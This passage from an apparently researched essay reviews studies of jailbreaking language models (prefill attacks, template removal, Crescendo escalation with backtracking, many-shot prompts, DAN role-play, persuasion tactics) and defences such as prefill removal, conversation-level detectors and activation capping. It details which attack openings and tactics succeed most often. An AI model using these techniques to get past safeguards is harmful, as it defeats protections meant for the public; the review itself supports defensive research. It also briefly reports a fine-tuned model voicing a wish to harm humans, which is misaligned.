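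They also sent every request 115 times with no prefill, to match the number of tries. This control is useful because some models fail under repetition alone. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests without any prefill. Most of the other large recent models were much more resistant until the researchers began prefilling their answers. The most effective single kind of prefill then succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests for five of the six models they examined most closely. With all 23 kinds available, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model and 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

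The wording of the opening mattered a great deal. Averaged over the six models, a generic phrase of agreement worked on 20% of requests, agreement that named the task on 47%, and text imitating an internal system message on 74%. The cheerful opening that was so effective in 2023 is now one of the weakest.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before the final answer, and an attacker can supply the opening words of either. When Struppek and colleagues supplied the start of the reasoning, several models wrote well-organised harmful instructions there and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks, which seems right, since anyone running the weights can read the reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted better, with an attack success rate of 25%, but the rate was at least 99% when they left its reasoning empty and supplied the start of the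 final answer instead.

Skipping the reasoning can make the model less useful to the attacker. The model normally scored 96% on a maths test, and almost every kind of opening lowered that by 10 to 54 percentage points. However, many harmful requests depend more on recalled facts than on long reasoning, and a version of the attack tailored to the model preserved most of the model's ability while still succeeding 92% of the time.

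The study reports high percentages, but automated judges did all the scoring, nobody checked whether the instructions were correct, and most requests were general questions that needed little reasoning. It shows that these models will discuss forbidden subjects at length, but it is weaker evidence that they would help a skilled attacker get past a difficult technical step.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported an even wider gap between asking and prefilling. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, it complied 0.3% of the time. When the opening of its answer was prefilled, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The researchers used the same short text every time, which makes it a universal jailbreak that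 an attacker would not need to adapt to each request. A tester who only typed plain questions into a chat window would have seen no sign of this weakness.

The 99.4% figure does not apply to every product built on Kimi. If the garden shop ran the model on its own server, and the server wrote everything except the customer's message, the customer could not prefill the model's reply. Prefilling requires access to the weights or an API that allows it. A customer with only a text box can ask the model to begin its reply in a certain way, but the model can still refuse, as Claude v1.3 did in *Jailbroken*.

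### Whether the template is to blame

The paper's results give some reason to doubt that the template itself causes the weakness, though the name ChatBug suggests it does. When Jiang and colleagues replaced Llama 3's template with one from another model, instead of removing it, the attack success rate barely changed, at 0.2% with one replacement and 1.5% with the other. They concluded that refusal training can carry over between templates. It did not in Vicuna, where another model's template raised the rate from 4% to 38%. Mistral refused more often with another model's template than with its own.

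A more direct test came in 2026, when Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, ran two small models with and without their templates. They used 210 harmful questions, first as complete questions and then as unfinished sentences that invite the model to supply the ending:

| Model | Template | Complete question | Unfinished sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
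| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Absent | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Present | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | Absent | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | Present | 42.4% | 65.5% |

The template made Llama safer and Qwen less safe. The threshold for a successful attack was low, since any answer that the judge gave a harm score above zero counted. In one check on complete questions, raising the threshold to the middle of the scale cut the success rate from 26% to 14%. Two small models are too few to show how templates usually affect safety, but they are enough to rule out the claim that a chat template always makes a model easier to misuse.

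Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two models. The template may activate everything the model learned as an assistant, including both answering helpfully and refusing, and the balance between the two may differ between developers. A plain text-completion tool is not necessarily safer than chat just because it has no roles or turns. Llama 3 refused almost every instruction with its template but gave harmful answers to half of them without it.

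Their work also shows why it helps an attacker to supply a half-written sentence. The model tended to refuse only after finishing the sentence, because it had learned from ordinary text not to break off in the middle. Some beginnings were much more effective than others. Phrases that introduce a method or a numbered step led to the most harmful responses, while openings that signalled a hypothetical or a correction did no better than a complete question.

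Template markers can also help defend a model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes reinserting the marker for the assistant's turn partway through an answer and reading the model's internal state there. That state distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones far more clearly than the state at the answer's last word, and the distinction grew clearer as the answer went on. So the model's internal state may still indicate that an answer is harmful long after the model has failed to refuse. The provider has to control the markers to use this method, as it does on its own servers.

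### Training, locking the format and removing prefill

Jiang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training Vicuna on 60% of their attack examples and testing it on the rest. After 20 passes through the training examples, openings tailored to each request worked 6% of the time, down from 89%, and removing the markers no longer worked at all. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and following instructions, fell from 6.28 to 6.02 out of ten. In the researchers' comparison, this moved it from roughly the level of the largest Llama 2 chat model to below the smallest. Stopping after five passes halved the drop in score, but the tailored openings still worked 31% of the time.

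The alternatives they tried were worse. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced the helpfulness score almost as much, to 6.07, and the tailored openings still worked 86% of the time. A method that adjusts token probabilities as the model writes reduced the score to 5.93, and a fixed opening still worked 90% of the time. Safety recovery examples seemed to reduce helpfulness less than any of these, but Qi and colleagues used a different model and a different test of helpfulness, so the results aren't directly comparable.

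It is also unclear how well such training works on wording it did not include. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to refuse 1,000 unfinished harmful sentences with three kinds of ending. Llama improved a lot on one kind and little on the other two, and it became more vulnerable to most kinds it had not seen. The same approach made Qwen3 produce harmful text more often, perhaps because Qwen tends to redirect a harmful request to something safe and the training made it refuse outright instead. Anyone who uses this training should test it with openings that it left out.

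A hosted provider can more simply stop callers from writing the format at all. The API accepts a list of messages, each with a role, and the server adds the markers. The server must also treat anything in a message that looks like a marker as ordinary characters. Otherwise a customer could type the end of their own turn and the start of the assistant's, making a text box as exposed as an API with prefill. Ordinary customers lose nothing under this restriction, but callers can still invent earlier messages, including ones in the assistant's name.

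Anthropic has also begun to check parts of the history. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that when a caller sends back a block of the model's earlier reasoning, Anthropic's API checks whether the system prompt, the tools or any message before the block has changed since the model produced it. For accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, a mismatch returns an error unless the caller chooses to have the block dropped. Older accounts get the error only if they ask for it. Anthropic lists this among changes that may break existing code, not as a defence against jailbreaks. The check would not necessarily catch an invented conversation that contained no reasoning blocks. Callers also can no longer switch off reasoning on this model, which matters because the attack that defeated gpt-oss-120b worked by skipping its reasoning.

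Removing prefill is the most direct fix for the weakness that produced the highest success rates. Anthropic had offered prefill as a way to steer Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), the release notes for its developer products, Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, "does not support prefilling assistant messages". The notes give no reason, so it is unclear whether the removal was a safety measure. OpenAI had already declined to offer the feature. Kien Do of TrendAI Research quotes an OpenAI engineer who told a developer asking for it that the company had no plans to allow it, though the engineer liked the idea.

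Removing prefill hurts developers who used it for harmless purposes. A program that needed structured data, for example, could write the first characters and let the model fill in the rest. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complained that the feature disappeared without a deprecation period and that existing requests now returned an error. Anthropic recommended rewriting prompts or using structured outputs, which make an answer follow a format the caller specifies. It had made structured outputs generally available for its 4.5 models a week before the Opus 4.6 launch.

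ProAndMax instead published a small library that turns the old prefill into a system prompt instruction telling the model how to begin. The result is often much the same for harmless uses, but it is less useful to an attacker because the model still writes its own first words and can start with a refusal.

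## Working out what many turns add to the risk

A customer who can't edit the template or prefill an answer can still influence the text before the next answer by talking to the model first. Researchers have built attacks that use this and report very high success rates. It is harder to establish how much of that success comes from the history, because an attacker who sends ten messages also has ten chances to succeed.

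### A request spread over harmless-looking messages

The best-known multi-turn attack is Crescendo, developed at Microsoft. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker opens with a general question about a subject, then asks the model to build on its own answers, each time moving a little closer to the forbidden material. No single message has to contain anything harmful. The researchers compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request more readily agree to a bigger one. They explain the effect in language models by the models' tendency to continue the pattern of recent text, especially text they wrote themselves.

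The researchers tested the idea on the largest Llama 2 model with a mild task, getting it to write a paragraph containing a swear word. Message A was a broad question about the topic, message B was a narrower question about one word, and message C was a request to use that word, referred to only as "it". They estimated compliance from the probability that the answer would begin with "Sure" rather than the "I" of "I cannot".

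| Messages sent | Estimated compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| B | 36.2% |
| A, B | 99.99% |
| B, C | 17.3% |
| A, B, C | 99.9% |
| A, B, then C with the word named | Under 1% |

Message B is the same in both of its rows, so the jump from 36% to nearly 100% must come from the earlier exchange. But that exchange was not enough by itself. The final request also had to refer to what the model had already written, because the model refused again when the request named the word. When the researchers fed the model's last answer back one sentence at a time, compliance rose as the text grew, and it still reached 100% after they deleted the most influential sentence. The rise faltered only where a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. These results come from one old model and one mild task, and the first word of an answer is a rough measure of compliance.

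The team got Crescendo to work by hand on nearly all of ten tasks against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, in at most four attempts each. In most attempts they also backtracked, editing a message the model had refused and sending it again, which removed the refusal from the history. Some chat products let users do this. Removing the refusal helps an attacker because, as Willison found in the first week of ChatGPT, a model that has refused once is harder to trick afterwards.

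Defences that work against single messages may not work against attacks spread over many turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined circuit breakers, a training method meant to disrupt a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. In earlier research on models trained this way, a range of unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. The model that scored them did not always follow the researchers' definition of success, so the researchers carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm that the weakness was real.

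### Hundreds of examples in one long prompt

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. During 2023 the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to about 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that uses the extra room by filling the prompt with hundreds of demonstrations of bad behaviour and putting the real request at the end. The model picks up the pattern just as it would learn a harmless task from examples.

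The attack's effectiveness followed a power law, up to hundreds of examples. Such a law typically has the form

−log P(harmful answer) ≈ C × n^(−α)

where n is the number of examples, and C and α are constants that depend on the model and the task. Suppose that α is ½ and that a single example gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer (both numbers are invented). Four examples then give 1%, 16 give 10%, 64 give 32% and 256 give 56%. A tester who stopped at four would think the model was fairly safe.

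Schaeffer, a co-author, notes that learning from harmless examples often follows the same kind of law, which suggests that developers would struggle to remove the weakness without damaging this useful ability. Further training against the attack only raised the number of examples the attack needed. Altering the prompt worked better and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Many-shot jailbreaking requires a long input but not multiple turns, since the attacker can paste every example into one message. When Russinovich and colleagues tried it for comparison, 128 examples came to about 33,000 tokens. The standard GPT-4 accepted only 8,000, so they had to use a version with a longer context window and reduce the number of examples to 100. A short limit on input would block the attack even in a chat product, while a tool that summarises long documents could be exposed to it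 without holding a conversation.

### Safeguards that weaken in long ordinary conversations

A long conversation can also weaken a model's safeguards when the user isn't trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which discusses people in distress, acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

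OpenAI published no measurements with this statement. They would have been useful because longer conversations produce more failures even if nothing degrades. If every reply had a fixed 0.5% chance of going wrong, a conversation with 200 replies would have a 63% chance of containing at least one bad reply. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the chance of a bad reply rises as the conversation gets longer.

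OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has since reported that an October update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* relayed the company's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, harder conversations. OpenAI then trained the model to read a request in light of earlier warning signs, according to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many failures remain. But the approach shows that a long history can also help the defender, because an earlier message may reveal the purpose of a later, innocent-looking request.

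### The argument that a long enough prompt always works

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, however small, some prompt will bring the behaviour out. They treat the model's probabilities as a mixture of two components,

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the share of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Refusal training makes α small but not zero. After the model has read a prompt s, the odds that it will continue in the manner of the bad component are

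α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Every sentence that the bad component would have been more likely to write multiplies these odds. Suppose they start at 1 to 10,000 and triple with each turn. After eight turns they are 6,561 to 10,000, and after nine they are 19,683 to 10,000, or about two to one in favour of bad behaviour. If a model started 10,000 times safer, at 1 to 100 million, its odds would pass even only eight turns later.

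The paper's first theorem puts the prompt length that is enough, counted in sentences, at

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where β is a lower limit on how much each sentence shifts the logarithm of the odds on average, and ε is how closely the model must come to match the bad component. The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, which is why making the behaviour much rarer buys so little. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour buys a bit more, since the attacker's text must then grow in proportion to the system prompt's length.

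The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model really does behave like a mixture of a good and a bad component.
- The two components remain distinguishable however long the text gets (though Wolf and colleagues also cover the case where the difference slowly shrinks).
- The bad component behaves badly whatever the prompt.
- The prompt can be as long as necessary, and nothing outside the model blocks it.

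The proof builds its prompt by sampling text from the bad component, which a real attacker does not have. Wolf and colleagues could not extract it either, so they substituted a second copy of a Llama 2 model that they had trained to behave badly. About three sentences of the copy's text were enough to make the original model behave badly too. However, they tested attitudes such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from technical help with a weapon, because a prompt cannot draw out instructions that the model has never learned.

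The argument is about the length of the text, not the number of turns. The theorem about conversations requires the user to write more than the theorem about single prompts does, because the model's early replies will probably come from the good component and strengthen it. If each user message triples the odds of the bad component but each reply halves them, it takes 23 turns instead of nine to pass even odds. If each reply cuts them to a third, the attacker makes no progress without writing longer messages.

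That seems to contradict Crescendo, where the model's replies helped the attacker. The results probably differ because the replies differ in content. A refusal, or even a remark that a word is controversial, makes the next refusal more likely. A full answer to an innocent question gives the attacker something to build on, and backtracking lets the attacker keep such answers while deleting the refusals.

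### Comparing single messages with conversations

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 10,389 scripted attacks, each with two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful aims. For comparison, a different program wrote single-message attacks with the same aims. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single-message attacks did worst, using six messages raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

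This comparison is biased towards multi-turn attacks. Song and colleagues included only multi-turn attacks that had already worked on test models, but the single messages came from another generator and were not filtered this way. Focusing on the categories where single messages did worst also exaggerates the gain from conversation, since some of those low scores will have been bad luck.

Cisco tested more capable models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran 2,006 single-message attacks on each of 15 closed models, plus 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all of them. These are some of the attack success rates:

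| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The increases for Claude and GPT-5.4 are large in relative terms, and their single-message scores alone showed almost no difference between the two. But the scores for the three Amazon Nova models fell by 26 to 35 percentage points. It seems unlikely that a longer conversation would make a model that much safer. The more likely reason is that Cisco used different prompts in the two tests, and the single-message set included tricks that worked well on Nova. If so, the difference in prompts could also explain part of the increases in the other rows.

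The 11.16% multi-turn rate for Claude is also the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak, and the average conversation contained nearly five attacks. Cisco chose many of its prompts because they were known to work, and it tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have. It also sells AI security products, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise that models are unsafe by themselves. None of this makes the results wrong, but they are better evidence that single-message scores can mislead than of how much a conversation adds to the risk.

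Cisco's cleanest comparison measures the effect of reasoning rather than the effect of turns. Cisco ran the same multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off, and the attacks succeeded half as often with it on.

### Extra attempts and lenient judges

A multi-turn attack usually comes with a program that retries, backtracks and starts again. When Russinovich and colleagues automated Crescendo, an average run against GPT-4 succeeded on 56.2% of 50 harmful tasks, and 98% of the tasks succeeded in at least one of ten runs. On the same tasks, a program that repeatedly rewrites its prompt scored 40% per run and 76% over ten runs. Crescendo did better on both measures, but ten runs of the weaker method succeeded on more tasks than an average single run of Crescendo.

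Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much such choices matter. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with settings close to the original papers and up to 50 messages to the target model. They then imposed a limit of ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they rescored the full-budget results and counted only successes on which three automated judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-5:

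| Attack | Original settings | Limited budget | Three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looked the most dangerous under its own scoring rules, but most of its lead disappeared under rules shared by all the methods. Crescendo rose from last place to second. Requiring three judges to agree may exclude some real successes, but a method that falls from 71% to 12% was probably getting credit for many answers that were not what the attacker wanted.

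The two attacks that held up best, X-Teaming and Crescendo, write each message after reading the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. This fits the idea that a conversation is useful to an attacker because of the model's replies, although the attacks also differ in other ways. Some success rates remained high, such as Crescendo's 67.3% against the older GPT-4o under both restrictions. Zhang and colleagues' results show how far published figures overstate multi-turn attacks, but because the team did not run the same requests as single messages, we can't tell how much of the remaining success depends on the conversation.

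The *MultiBreak* results depend on the same choices. On one small DeepSeek model, one judge counted 83% of the attacks as successful, while a second judge counted 27%. Against Llama 3.1, success rose from 63% with one try to 96% with ten, according to the second judge.

### Replaying the same attacks without their history

The most direct way to test what earlier messages add is to remove them from a real attack. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) used 4,371 attempts from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI payment agent into sending money to forbidden recipients. Uchibeke replayed each attempt on 14 recent models, once with only the attacker's final message and once with all the attacker's messages in order. An attack succeeded if the money went to a forbidden recipient, so no judge had to interpret an answer. These attacks targeted an operator's payment rules rather than a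 trained refusal, but they still test whether earlier messages help an attack succeed.

At the three policy levels where some recipients were allowed and others were not, the results were:

| Type of attack | Final message only | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| Fake structured data | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| False claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
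| All other types | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |

Nearly all of the gain came from one technique, which worked on seven of the 14 models. The attacker imitated the output of the agent's own verification tool to make the recipient look already approved. The earlier messages mattered here because they planted a false fact, not because they gradually wore the model down. Some attackers may also have put the fake output in an earlier message, in which case the final message alone would not have contained the attack.

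Replaying fixed messages probably understates what a live attacker could do. The strongest attacks in *MT-JailBench* adapt to the target model, but the contestants had written their messages in response to a different agent's replies and could not adapt them to the new models. The successes were also few and came from a small number of people, with a single session accounting for 67 of the 140. Uchibeke founded the company that sells the payment safeguard tested in the same study, but this conflict of interest matters less here than in the rest of the paper because these figures come from runs without the safeguard.

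### Why checking one message at a time fails

When the garden shop's customer asks "How deep?", a filter that reads only that message cannot determine that the question is about tulips. Crescendo exploits the same limitation. Its last message worked when it used "it" and failed when it named the word, so the version that worked also gave a filter less to detect. A stricter filter does not help much, because the same short follow-up questions are common in innocent conversations.

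The obvious remedy is to have the filter read more of the conversation. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tried this with an existing detector called GradSafe. It calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make the model answer a message with "Sure". That direction of change, the gradient, tends to be similar for different harmful requests, so the detector scores a message by

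cos(its gradient, average gradient of known harmful requests)

The researchers applied the detector to one user message at a time, to groups of neighbouring messages, or to all the user messages in a conversation together. When it produced several scores for a conversation, they kept the highest. They measured its accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

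With groups of three messages, the detector scored 0.98 at distinguishing 537 attacks written by people from tidy, harmless conversations written by another model. When the harmless conversations were 2,000 real ones, its score fell to 0.76. The threshold that had worked best on the artificial conversations flagged 91% of the real ones, which would make the detector unusable in a product.

Reading more messages did not help either. These are the scores against real conversations, using Llama 3.1:

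| Attacks | One message at a time | Three at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Sheta and colleagues think the harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. On a Qwen model the order reversed and reading all the messages together worked best, though it scored only 0.59. There is therefore no general rule about how much of a conversation to read.

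The scores below 0.5 mean that successful Crescendo attacks looked more innocent to the detector than ordinary conversations did. The attackers' messages were neutral and formal, while real users are often emotional or bring up sensitive subjects. The unsafe material was in the model's replies, which this detector doesn't check because it is designed to act before the model answers. A filter on the replies can check that material. In the original Crescendo tests, the attack succeeded on all ten tasks against Google's Gemini app with one model, but it triggered an output filter on two of them.

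Users can also spread a harmful request over separate conversations, and even a filter that reads a whole chat will miss the intent behind it. OpenAI's 2026 update addresses this with safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in a later chat. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and so far uses them only for risks of suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though it says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. The summaries depend on the provider recognising the same user, so they could not connect the parts of a request if someone asked each from a different account.

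## Working out what a human-like character adds to the risk

A chat product presents the model as someone to talk to, with a name, a manner and views about what it should not do. Users respond by flattering it, pleading with it or asking it to pretend to be somebody else. If these approaches work because the model imitates a person, a tool without a character might be harder to misuse. But if they work because the model has learned how people write, any interface that accepts free text has the same weakness.

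### The assistant as one character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a view that other writers had been discussing since at least 2022. A model that predicts text well must predict what the people in the text will say, so it learns from novels, speeches and forums to imitate many characters. Later training refines one of them, the assistant, who is helpful and polite and declines certain requests. On this view, refusing is one of the assistant's traits, so a user who gets the model to write as another character may get one who doesn't refuse.

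This view helps explain some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it, the model also began to produce text expressing a wish to harm humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is only following instructions, and that training changed the model's idea of the assistant to match.

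The gibberish strings that computers find by search are harder to explain this way, since there is no reason to expect an assistant to be more obliging towards people who type gibberish. Marks and colleagues suggest that the strings spoil the model's portrayal of the assistant, much as drink might spoil a novelist's portrayal of a character. That may be true, but the explanation is hard to test if cases that don't fit can be put down to a spoiled portrayal. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the view accounts for.

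### DAN and the prompts that people shared

The best-known attempt to swap the character is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to Business Insider, a college student studying electrical engineering wrote the first version in about an hour and posted it on Reddit in December 2022. Other users there were already getting ChatGPT to play "evil" versions of itself, but he wanted a neutral version that ignored its preset restrictions. He thought those restrictions were also blocking harmless material. By early 2023 another user had written "DAN 5.0", which threatened to take points from the character if it refused. Futurism quoted that user as saying that ChatGPT still sometimes "snaps awake" and starts refusing again if a request is too obvious.

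Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, which the researchers grouped by wording into 131 families. The basic DAN family was the earliest and spread the most widely, but it stopped spreading in October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching against it. Most of the jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter that blocked the jailbreaks would therefore tend to block ordinary role-play too, and Claude v1.3 had already made this kind of mistake by refusing a harmless role-play request.

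The researchers tried 55 of the prompts with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions when asked plainly, 69% on average with a jailbreak prompt, and nearly all of them with the best prompt. The 41% was high because the list included legal advice, financial advice and political campaigning, so the 69% is weak evidence of how the model handles dangerous requests. Some prompts backfired. One turned the model into a character who existed only to satisfy men's desires, and the model then declined, in character, to write campaign emails that it would otherwise have written. This failure supports the idea that a model takes on a whole character rather than merely dropping its rules.

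After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. The update had probably taught the system to recognise familiar wording, which is easier than teaching a model to stay in character.

### Measuring drift from the assistant

DAN itself is history, but role-play still works on some more recent models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured what happens inside three open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same 240 questions as itself and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity. They then calculated

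v = average activity as the assistant − average activity in the other roles

This gives a direction inside the model, and the model's position along that direction shows how closely it is keeping to the assistant character. Anthropic had earlier found similar patterns, which it calls persona vectors, for individual character traits.

Prompts that gave the models a character likely to comply drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions asked plainly. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity towards the assistant character, harmful answers became much less common. The models usually still answered, but harmlessly. This result is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the character and saw the behaviour change.

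Moving away from the assistant is not always dangerous. In another test, a model took on a role, answered an unrelated question and then received a harmful one. Its position relative to the assistant during the first answer had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the second answer was harmful, so position accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

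Models also drifted when nobody asked them to play a role. The researchers had other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Help with coding and writing kept the models close to the assistant character, while therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI drew them away from it. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how much that position had changed since the previous answer. The model's position therefore depended more on what the user had just said than on where the model had been before, which is evidence against the idea that a conversation's length alone weakens the character. However, people's messages also depend on what came earlier.

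The drift can also reverse. In one conversation, Alibaba's Qwen model played a broker of insider information and answered several unethical questions. A series of ordinary how-to questions then moved it back towards the assistant persona, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

To hold a model to its character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position, τ, and corrected the model's internal activity, h, whenever it fell below it:

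h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position, and v has length one. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 6, the formula changes nothing. On the Qwen and Llama models, enforcing a minimum cut harmful answers to the role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. The attacks had worked at least 65% of the time, so about a quarter or more of them must still have succeeded.

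None of the models was among the most capable of its time, and none used reasoning. Anyone running downloaded weights could also leave out the correction.

### Persuading a model as one persuades a person

A user can also try to persuade the assistant as a salesperson would, without changing its character. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Call Me A Jerk*, using seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was on the team. In 28,000 conversations, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Compliance rose from 33% with control messages to 72% with persuasive ones.

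Calling a user a jerk is harmless, and GPT-4o mini was a small model that did not reason before answering. The follow-up study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), was a harder test. It used three newer models with reasoning switched on (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) and asked only about making regulated drugs or their ingredients. Across 126,000 conversations (six substances, seven principles, two versions of each message and 500 repetitions per model), compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

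| Principle | What the message suggested | Insult, 2025 | Drug synthesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert was asking or had vouched for the user | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | The model had just granted a milder request | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | The user admired the model | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user had made an effort for the model | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
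| Scarcity | Time was running out | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | Others commonly did the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | The person asking was like family | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Newer models still respond to persuasion. Compliance rose for every persuasion principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The average increase was less than half as large as in 2025, but Meincke and colleagues point out that the request was also harder. The models sometimes detected the persuasion, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to flatter it. All three were among their makers' smaller models, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

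The team chose substances that the models sometimes explained how to make and sometimes refused to, because persuasion can't make a visible difference where the answer is always the same. The starting rate of 35% therefore doesn't show how often these models explain drug syntheses in general.

The controls also complicate the claim that persuasion gets past safeguards. Compliance with the control messages ranged from 19% to 57%, a much wider gap than persuasion produced on average. Judging by the published examples, the control for commitment was the bare question, which got an answer 47% of the time. The messages using authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all got answers less often, so an attacker who used one of them might have done better to ask plainly.

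Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 explained how to make a steroid 6% of the time for "a woman you have never seen before" and 66% of the time for "your sister". The social cue mattered, but part of the difference may arise because the stranger made the request look more suspicious, rather than because the sister made it more persuasive.

Commitment, social proof and scarcity did work better than asking the question alone. Commitment had the largest effect, but in its published example the model has already explained how to make a related substance. The model may therefore have continued the pattern of its own text, as in Crescendo, without anything like a person's wish to be consistent.

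### Whether training on approval is to blame

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training can cause it because the people who rank a model's answers often prefer ones that agree with them. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a true one. Chat models would also abandon a correct answer when the user asked whether they were sure. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, and traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

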